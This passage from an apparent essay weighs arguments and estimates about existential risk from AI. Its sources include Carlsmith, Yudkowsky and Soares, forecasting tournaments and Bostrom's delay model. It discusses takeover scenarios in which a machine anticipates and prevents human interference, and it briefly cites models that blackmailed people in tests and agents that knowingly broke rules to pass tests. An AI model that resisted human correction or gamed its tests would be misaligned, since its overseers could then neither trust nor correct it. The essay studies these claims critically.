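In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, which need not have taken a major change of mind. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45% would bring the product to nearly 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, especially the 65% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, given how fast AI has progressed since. But replacing that 65% with 100% and leaving the other numbers alone would raise the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because most of his doubt was about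 what happens after people can build the machines.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls one danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give anything a probability of 95% or 99%, so each extra stage tends to lower the product, whether or not it adds real uncertainty. A standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2%, but he won. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had survived five stages would surely have had a better than even chance at the sixth.

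The fallacy comes from the probabilities people choose and from treating a stage as essential when the same outcome could happen without it. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier stages.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) puts an 85% chance on the technology arriving by 2070, 95% on safe systems being much harder to build, and 95% on catastrophe if both are true, which multiply to about 77%. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions together, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith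 should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid one.

The estimated probability of catastrophe depends on whether catastrophe or safety is treated as the outcome that requires several things to happen. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, its probability is 26%. If safety requires six things to go right, with the same 80% chance for each, the probability of safety is 26% and that of catastrophe is 74%. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the dispute is about which description fits the world.

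Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried to allow for it. He rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated both versions as the chances that people will be fine, in case the gloomy wording had influenced him. He doesn't claim that this is much of a test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises. But he points out that a short argument has its own bias, because some outcomes require many separate events and a short argument can make that easy to miss.

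Listing many alternative routes can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the total probability look too high, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Suppose a listener hears six separate ways that AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 74%. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 11%. People who are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 99% are probably also reluctant to assign one as low as 1% to a story they have heard in detail.

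Sceptics can fairly multiply several probabilities when judging one specific story. Alexander's version requires a machine with a particular sort of goal, access to nuclear weapons and nobody to interrupt it, so it deserves a low probability. But the story doesn't need the third premise, because nobody in it tries to correct the machine. Without that premise, five steps at 80% each give 33%, compared with 26% for six.

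The claim that AI will cause *some* existential catastrophe is much less specific. Grace reduces the general case for worry to three claims: superhuman machines will be goal-directed, their goals will be very bad, and they will therefore probably make the future very bad. She says the third could come true in two ways. The machines might destroy humanity quickly, or they might gradually accumulate power until they control the future. A sceptic who shows that a sudden attack would fail has answered only part of that argument.

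### What forecasters think

Researchers can also ask people for the probability of the whole chain instead of estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, did this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, and 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. These were the median forecasts for AI.

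| Group | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | AI causes human extinction, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Experts on the subject | 12% | 3% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe on this scale would probably leave survivors, but they still considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that this may be because a machine, unlike a virus, could hunt down the survivors. He had previously put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, but he says tournaments like this one seem trustworthy, so he asks whether he should lower his estimate.

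The two groups argued for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but their views hardly converged. The institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Neither side moved much towards the other, and by the end the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some reasons for the disagreement. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The concerned group's main cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI harmfully seeks power. Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. Two often-debated topics, progress in many AI abilities and the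 near-term economic effects of AI, were not strong cruxes for either group. The groups disagreed less about longer periods, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

Forecasters' skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to this one. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that had answers within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' forecast was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk that depend on slow progress, but it gives little reason to distrust estimates that are low because the forecaster expects people to keep control of very capable machines. The experts' estimates have a weakness too, because people who already think AI could end the world are more likely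 to become experts on that risk.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will change the world as slowly as earlier technologies did, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but AI has never wiped out a civilisation, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how good a forecaster is at judging events this rare. If one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, humanity's continued survival won't show which estimate was better.

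Richards and colleagues likewise think that the unknowns multiply so quickly that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. They also warn against arguing that extinction deserves priority at any probability because an infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. They see the same reasoning in Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They compare AI with an asteroid strike, a real threat on which governments spend relatively little.

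This is a good objection to anyone who argues from infinite harm. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks the risk is 3%, or even 0.38%, because people routinely take precautions against ordinary dangers that are less likely than that. Richards and colleagues would reply that the true probability is far lower, but they would also be relying on an estimate.

Carlsmith makes a modest case for using numbers. He argues that people who try to influence the future are already betting on what will happen, even if they never state any odds, and that a phrase like "significant risk" can hide a large disagreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds an interactive model from his premises and argues that such models help people on different sides of the debate communicate. A model makes it easier to find out whether two people disagree about how machines will behave or about how governments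 will respond, though it doesn't make the inputs reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 5% is too fragile to justify an expensive policy, particularly when its author says it depends on his mood. But refusing to estimate the risk doesn't show that it is small, and governments still have to decide what to do. Some decisions don't need a precise figure. Richards and colleagues think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and that is sensible whether the risk of extinction is 0.12% or 20%. Supporters of a policy that makes sense at 20% but not at 0.12% need evidence about particular premises, not just forecasts.

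### What is left if the cure scenario is wrong

Nielsen thinks the debate focuses too much on whether machines will escape human control. People who find this implausible often conclude that AI poses no existential risk, but he says the underlying danger is the power the machines confer, no matter who uses it. A deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons.

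He worries that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that sped up science might find in a few years what people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never have discovered. It would also reduce the skill and money needed to use such a technology.

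Nielsen illustrates this with a doomsday cult that asks a machine to help it cause a pandemic. The machine understands the request perfectly and has no goals of its own. Companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts this would protect people for long. Armies and other groups will want models without these limits, and people can often remove the limits from a model whose internal settings are public.

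The story requires people who want mass death and are competent enough to cause it. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Yet its attacks killed only dozens. A sceptic can take this as evidence that even a large, well-equipped group finds mass killing difficult. Nielsen answers that a superintelligence could supply the competence such groups have lacked.

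Nielsen also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that might kill billions of people without causing extinction. His argument, like the cure scenario, depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments, materials and practical skill.

Richards and colleagues mention a route to disaster that doesn't need superintelligence. If a government built AI into an automatic nuclear strike system, a fairly stupid program could start a war by mistake. They think flawed, limited systems are more likely than brilliant ones to cause deaths on a large scale. Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out both this kind of accident and Nielsen's cult, because it covers only machines that seek power for themselves.

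Refuting the cure scenario therefore removes only part of the total risk. Suppose someone puts a 2% chance on a catastrophe caused by a machine with the wrong goal and a 3% chance on one caused by people using an obedient machine, counting only whichever happens first. Their total is 5%. If they become convinced that machines will always do what their makers mean, the total falls to about 3%, or possibly a little more, since some of the people giving the orders might have terrible intentions. Giving up the premises about capability would lower both risks. If no machine can become much more capable than people, or if intelligence can't overcome the shortage of experiments and physical resources, Nielsen's cult gets much less help too. Pinker's argument that nobody would build such a foolish machine doesn't reduce the risk from people using an obedient one, whereas Javorsky's account of why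 biology is slow would reduce both risks if it also applied to weapons.

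## How the scenario is used to persuade

A writer can use the cure scenario to illustrate how a badly chosen goal leads to harm, to prove that such a disaster is possible, or to suggest that one is likely. A safety film about a chip-pan fire can do the first two. It shows how water spreads burning oil and proves that a kitchen can burn down this way, but finding out how many kitchens do requires the fire service's records.

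Each use is open to different objections, and readers can lose track of this when a writer switches between uses without saying so.

### From "might" to "will"

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander introduces the missile plan cautiously, writing that launching the missiles "might be" a relatively easy solution for a machine that cared only about cancer. He then says that simple goals are "likely to go very wrong" and, in his next answer, that giving a superintelligence an open-ended goal without human instincts to balance it "will usually lead to disaster". He later calls any command based on doing what people want "practically guaranteed to fail".

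To justify "usually", Alexander would need some idea of what proportion of such goals end badly. He attributes the claim to "many computer scientists" and then describes the machine that calculates pi, but he calls this a "deliberately extreme example", which can't show what usually happens. He does support "practically guaranteed" by arguing that changing people's minds, if necessary by brain surgery, is almost always easier than curing cancer. But that assumes the machine is free to change their minds before it asks permission, as Loosemore pointed out about a similar story.

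In a note on the FAQ, an editor now warns that it is several years out of date but still recommends it as an introduction for lay readers. The recommendation is reasonable if they read the story as an illustration. The story has aged more as a forecast, because Alexander wrote it when, by his account, no AI could pass a first-grade reading test.

Russell's 2019 article in the *New York Times* presents the climate controller as a question beginning "What if", which commits him to nothing, but the sentences around it are much firmer. Russell says that if people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are, "we lose", and then that the machine "will anticipate all the ways in which a human might interfere" and act first to prevent them. A reader who accepts the question as harmless speculation is also told, as fact, that the machine would resist and win.

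The article ends with an analogy in which a bus driver is taking all of humanity towards a cliff and promises that the bus will run out of fuel first. Russell aims this at sceptics who say that superintelligent machines will never arrive. It is a good reply to anyone who admits that such machines would be dangerous, but it doesn't answer sceptics like Pinker, who doubt that they would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. In the first part they argue for the title's unhedged prediction, in the second they tell a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction, and in the third they discuss what to do.

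Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that their story "isn't a prediction" and that stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that the real future will be full of strange details that readers would find hard to believe, so their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

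Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing still, by showing how many different paths lead to ruin. But a hundred stories by the same two writers are not a hundred pieces of evidence, because if they all assume that the machine will be hostile and will win, they will all end the same way, whatever the real odds are. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a story of their own. In their experience, the hopeful ones make the AI "unrealistically easy to align" or "unrealistically powerless". Sceptics dispute that these assumptions are unrealistic.

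### Why detail makes a story convincing

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The pair can't be more likely, because whenever both happen, the one does too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the mistake among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason for the break.

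The cure scenario supplies reasons in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone this century. Suppose also that one in ten of those disasters would start with a machine told to cure a disease, and that one in five of *those* would involve nuclear missiles. Alexander's story then has a probability of

5% × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.1%.

The scenario is fifty times less likely than the bare claim that AI kills everyone, but many people would find it easier to believe because they can see how each step leads to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that each choice in their story may seem plausible by itself, but that just a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely.

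Hearing a story can still be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who couldn't imagine how a well-meant instruction might lead to disaster now knows one way it could, and there may be others like it. How much this should raise their estimate of the risk depends on how likely those ways are, not on how clearly they can picture the missiles.

Sceptics sometimes make the reverse mistake and treat a flaw in one story as a flaw in the general claim. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, does this in a remark quoted by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Shermer says all doomsday scenarios involve a long series of conditions, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". That is true of any single scenario, but a failed condition in Sable's story does not rule out a different route to the same outcome.

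### What critics made of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received mixed reviews. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, complains that the book hardly explains some of the premises it depends on. Her main example is fast takeoff, a rapid jump from machines below human ability to machines far above it. She says the idea gets two sentences in the introduction, although the book's claim that humanity will have only one chance seems to rest on it. If machines improve gradually, people can learn from the earlier ones.

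Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong post replying to her review of the book, Collier accepted that some of her wording had been too extreme. She still thinks the book's argument depends on "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general intelligence and the systems before it.

Collier also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence when it helps them and relying on pure reasoning when it doesn't. For instance, they argue that AI will have strange, unpredictable values because engineers now grow these systems through training instead of designing them by hand. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand. This suggests that modern training methods are not what convinced him, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, since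 he could have had a different good argument then.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are much more hostile. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. In the chapter that argues that AI will have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company and its AI. They say the chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research".

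The book's online supplement lists real cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, models that cheated at programming, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect such behaviour if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human. They are right that the cases don't favour *alien* drives. But as one commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so the objection weakens the book's particular theory but leaves most of the general worry in place.

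They add that suspecting a well-behaved AI of secret hostility is like suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hostility, but Yudkowsky and Soares make the weaker claim that friendliness is poor evidence of a system's motives when it was trained to sound friendly. People also know far more about colleagues' usual motives than about an AI's.

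Alexander reviewed the book on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls its second part a "sci-fi story" with appropriate caveats. He is much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. He puts the chance of a catastrophe below 25%, whereas he thinks their Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95–99%. He accepts the mechanism the book illustrates, so the stories alone evidently don't establish how likely it is.

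### Science fiction and religion

The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". That may be a fair judgement of its prose, but a badly written story can have a sound argument behind it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* more usefully argues that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

The comparison with religion is more serious, because it partly concerns how people treat evidence. In a 2022 essay for *Quanta*, which Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* quotes at length, Mitchell wrote that to many outsiders the effort to align AI "looks something like a religion". She mentioned its revered leaders, "unquestioned doctrine" and devoted disciples, who fight a potentially all-powerful enemy. Barnett and colleagues similarly say the book's method is closer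 to theology than to science. They argue that its long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist yield no predictions that anyone could check today.

"Unquestioned doctrine" is an odd description of a field whose members argue so much. Mitchell herself reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's joke that AI alignment now has "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. Carlsmith published numbers for each of his premises and later changed his estimate, and Collier attacks the book from inside the movement. The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky. He has admitted he was wrong to doubt neural networks, but Collier observes that the core of his story did not change when they turned out to work.

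Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, makes both charges in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), a response to Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He dismisses the idea that AI could improve itself as something Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, and says the companies want to summon "an AI messiah".

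An idea's age doesn't show that it is wrong, and researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Newport's claim that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" would be much more convincing if he had named them. One reader objected that, within 2026, leading models went from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, to solving it completely. A perfect score would not make a model superintelligent, but progress that fast would make it harder to be confident that the missing innovations are far off.

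Newport is more persuasive about how believing in superintelligence affects people. Those who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race may care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the break-in at Hugging Face, which he compares to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not extinction. If he is right about the attitude, it is also a reason to doubt that engineers would be careful enough to prevent something worse.

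### Is the story an advertisement?

A company that warns its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the focus on extinction, distrusts such warnings partly because they come from people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The cure scenario is open to the same suspicion. It starts with a machine already powerful enough to cure cancer, so a listener may reject the ending and still be impressed by the machine.

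Warnings about AI have drawn people into building it. The Spectator Australia recounts that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet their first funder. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start it. Transformer's review of the book calls his warnings "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

The people giving the warnings weren't necessarily trying to sell anything. Bostrom and Alexander had no product of their own to promote when they told their stories, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building the product at all. Newport thinks OpenAI's plan to sell shares may have encouraged it to chase good test results, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks sincere belief explains their behaviour.

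Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction increases investment and found none. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and made more people worry. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and so also has a stake in defending the warnings.

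Yampolskiy makes the opposite charge, saying that fear of regulation gives researchers and executives whose careers depend on AI every reason to deny that it is dangerous. Both motives are plausible, and a company could act on both by advertising a remote danger while resisting rules on its current products. Appeals to motive can explain any statement a company makes, so they don't help us decide whether it is true, but they are a good reason to want outsiders to check what companies say about their own models.

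### Does it distract from present harms?

Many critics care less about whether the scenario is true than about the problems it distracts from. Mitchell, Gebru and others want more attention for harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Thorstad also makes this argument, and says political leaders use distant risks to divert attention from their failure to deal with present ones.

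Swoboda and colleagues turned such remarks into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

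For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would be a distraction. The legal effect is the easiest to check. In 2024, the governor of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google took its image generator offline when it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present scandals still get executives' attention. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while worry about extinction increased.

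They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", which seems right given the evidence they had. But funding that grew might have grown faster without the competition, and they admit that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about extinction might think a laboratory wastes effort when it cleans its training data to reduce bias.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the public's reaction in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants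 were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them stop caring about the present. It is weaker evidence about legislators and charities, who have a fixed amount of time or money and may have to choose between the two even if they care about both. A critic who wants to keep the distraction argument should therefore look for particular budgets or bills that lost out to concerns about the future.

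Even if the scenario were proven to distract from other problems, that would not make it false. Alexander complains about people who say that "the real danger" is something else, when both dangers could be real. He recalls that in early 2020, while COVID was still confined to China, some people warned that worrying about a pandemic might distract from anti-Chinese racism. The racism was a real problem, but the pandemic still happened.

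### The promise of a cure

People who want to build powerful AI tell their own stories about cancer, and *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) collects examples. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI could help "cure all disease". The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has promised to turn most cancers into manageable conditions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised vaccine for his dog.

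Demsas shows that people who promise cures from AI don't all mean the same thing. Hassabis means specialised tools like AlphaFold, which speed up the search for drugs. ChatGPT helped a dog's owner find the right people and techniques for a vaccine, but didn't make the vaccine itself. Amodei relies on AI that builds better AI until it can solve almost anything. The word "cure" is also ambiguous. Epidemiologists sometimes count patients as cured if, after five years, their prospects are the same as everyone else's. By that standard, earlier diagnosis alone would help a great deal. About 99% of people whose breast cancer is found before it spreads survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant parts of the body.

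Blurring these meanings has much the same effect as shifting from "might" to "will". AlphaFold's success is evidence that specialised tools help biologists, but only weak evidence that a superintelligence would cure cancer. It is no reason to hurry towards building a superintelligence, since people can have the tools without one.

The promise is most persuasive as an argument against delay. Russell's figure of one cancer death every 3.5 seconds comes to about nine million a year, so each year of caution seems to allow nine million deaths. A year's delay would cause that many deaths only if the machine would have prevented all of them as soon as it was ready, and if nothing less dangerous could have prevented any of them. The slow experiments and trials that Javorsky describes make the first assumption very doubtful, and earlier diagnosis is a counterexample to the second.

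Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They agree that such machines could help cure cancer and many other diseases, but call "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could build them later. They then present another dichotomy, between "rushing recklessly ahead and killing everyone" and taking the time to do it properly. They are right that a cure could still come after a delay, though someone who has cancer now could reasonably object that it would come too late for them. But they assume that going ahead would kill everyone, much as the argument they are answering assumes it would save everyone.

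### Mockery and accusations of denial

Sceptics often ridicule the silliest version of the scenario, such as a genius that can think of nothing but paperclips. Yampolskiy has collected a long list of their insults, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". This ridicule doesn't answer the general argument, which assumes only a powerful machine whose priorities are wrong in some important way.

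Worriers choose easy targets too. Early in his article on why the experts are wrong, Russell reports the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He is right that such arguments hardly deserve an answer, but refuting them doesn't answer Grace or Thorstad. Alexander's review lists many bad objections, which he calls "insane moon" arguments. To his credit, he starts with one he considers reasonable, that the danger depends on many uncertain steps and may be a century away. He also suggests that people reject the danger because believing in it would be inconvenient, then imagines a sceptic saying that he believes in it because he needed a crusade in his twenties.

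Yampolskiy goes further in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which he wrote alone before the survey with Ambartsoumean. He compares "denial" of AI risk to climate change denial and to tobacco companies' assurances that cigarettes were safe. He argues that people should openly criticise misplaced scepticism about AI because it will take resources away from making AI safe, just as climate denial delayed action.

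The comparison depends on a similar scientific consensus. Climate scientists have measured the warming and can explain it with well-tested physics. Yampolskiy appeals to a consensus in "the AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they were already worried. He also says that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, since knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. The distinction is sensible, but if only safety researchers count as experts, their agreement is unsurprising. He quotes a 2009 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical "overall" about an intelligence explosion and about losing control of machines on a large scale.

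Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that the worry is respectable, but they don't show agreement about how likely extinction is, because people could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Yampolskiy partly concedes the point. He reserves the word "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable label for doubts about future superintelligent machines, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test machines that don't exist. The comparison therefore loses most of its force in the debate about extinction. His strongest argument against the sceptics is that nothing could stop someone from deliberately building a dangerous AI. That is a reason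 to fear malicious people, but it doesn't support the claim that a machine given a well-meant order would kill everyone.

### Using the scenario fairly

A writer could keep most of what is good in Alexander's story by adding a few sentences. They could explain that a planner scored only on the number of cancer cases might choose a plan that kills the patients, which shows why it matters what a score leaves out. They could then say that developers don't write goals for today's language models this way, but do reward AI agents with imperfect scores, and that some agents have knowingly broken rules to pass a test. Readers would learn how the failure works and what evidence there is for something like it, without being led to think anyone has shown it to be likely.

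A writer who thinks the scenario is likely should argue for that separately, giving an estimate, the reasons for it, and the obstacles the machine would have to overcome. Replacing the missiles with another weapon, or cancer with carbon dioxide, also helps to show whether the argument depends on those details. If it works only with missiles that leave no survivors, the writer should tell readers.

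Sceptics can fairly call the missile story far-fetched, but they should also say whether they reject the general claim that a very capable machine with flawed priorities could cause a catastrophe and, if so, which premise they think is false.

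## Whether precautions could do more harm than the danger

A person can accept that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone and still oppose the usual precautions, on the grounds that they would do more harm than the danger itself. Some critics think that slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it prevented. Others think that restricting who may build it would create new dangers. Three philosophers have argued that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse.

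### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, each year of delay costs lives. It may also save lives, if people use the year to make extinction less likely. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of extinction × lives lost in an extinction > lives lost by waiting.

Suppose the AI would prevent half of all deaths as soon as it arrived, so that 31 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. Suppose also that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the research would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to justify the delay. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 80 billion people not yet born, a reduction of about 0.035 points would be enough.

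| Risk of extinction without the delay | Reduction from a year's research | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 80 million | 880 million |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 8 million | 88 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.8 million | 8.8 million |

On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should go ahead, whether or not they count future people. At 1%, the answer depends on whether future people count.

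The assumed figure of 31 million lives lost is probably too high, because a cure saves nobody until it reaches patients. Antiviral drugs cure about 95% of the people who take them for hepatitis C, but according to coverage that Demsas cites, two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed case against long delays, although his earlier book did much to make the danger famous. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

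Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching the machine kills everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it whenever

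(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Never launching the machine is also a weak comparison, because people could launch it later, once they had made it safer. Bostrom therefore calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. These are some of the results in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

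| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The top row is more reasonable than it first looks, because if the risk never falls, waiting gains nothing and people go on dying in the meantime. Delay is most useful when safety research is making steady progress but still has a lot left to do.

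The results depend heavily on how much people value distant years. With no safety progress and a 50% risk, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom represents a 40-year life expectancy as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a short wait is worthwhile at the actual death rate when the risk starts above about 6%, compared with about 19% at Bostrom's rate.

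### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive now. He acknowledges that very long delays can be right if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk, as he argued in 2003. When readers objected to this narrower view, he replied that he would not endorse it all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

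One of those readers pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong reason not to decide the question on the narrow view alone. Still, most people favour the living to some extent. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

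Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom is right that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who ought to make it, but a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing wrong even if the odds favoured surgery.

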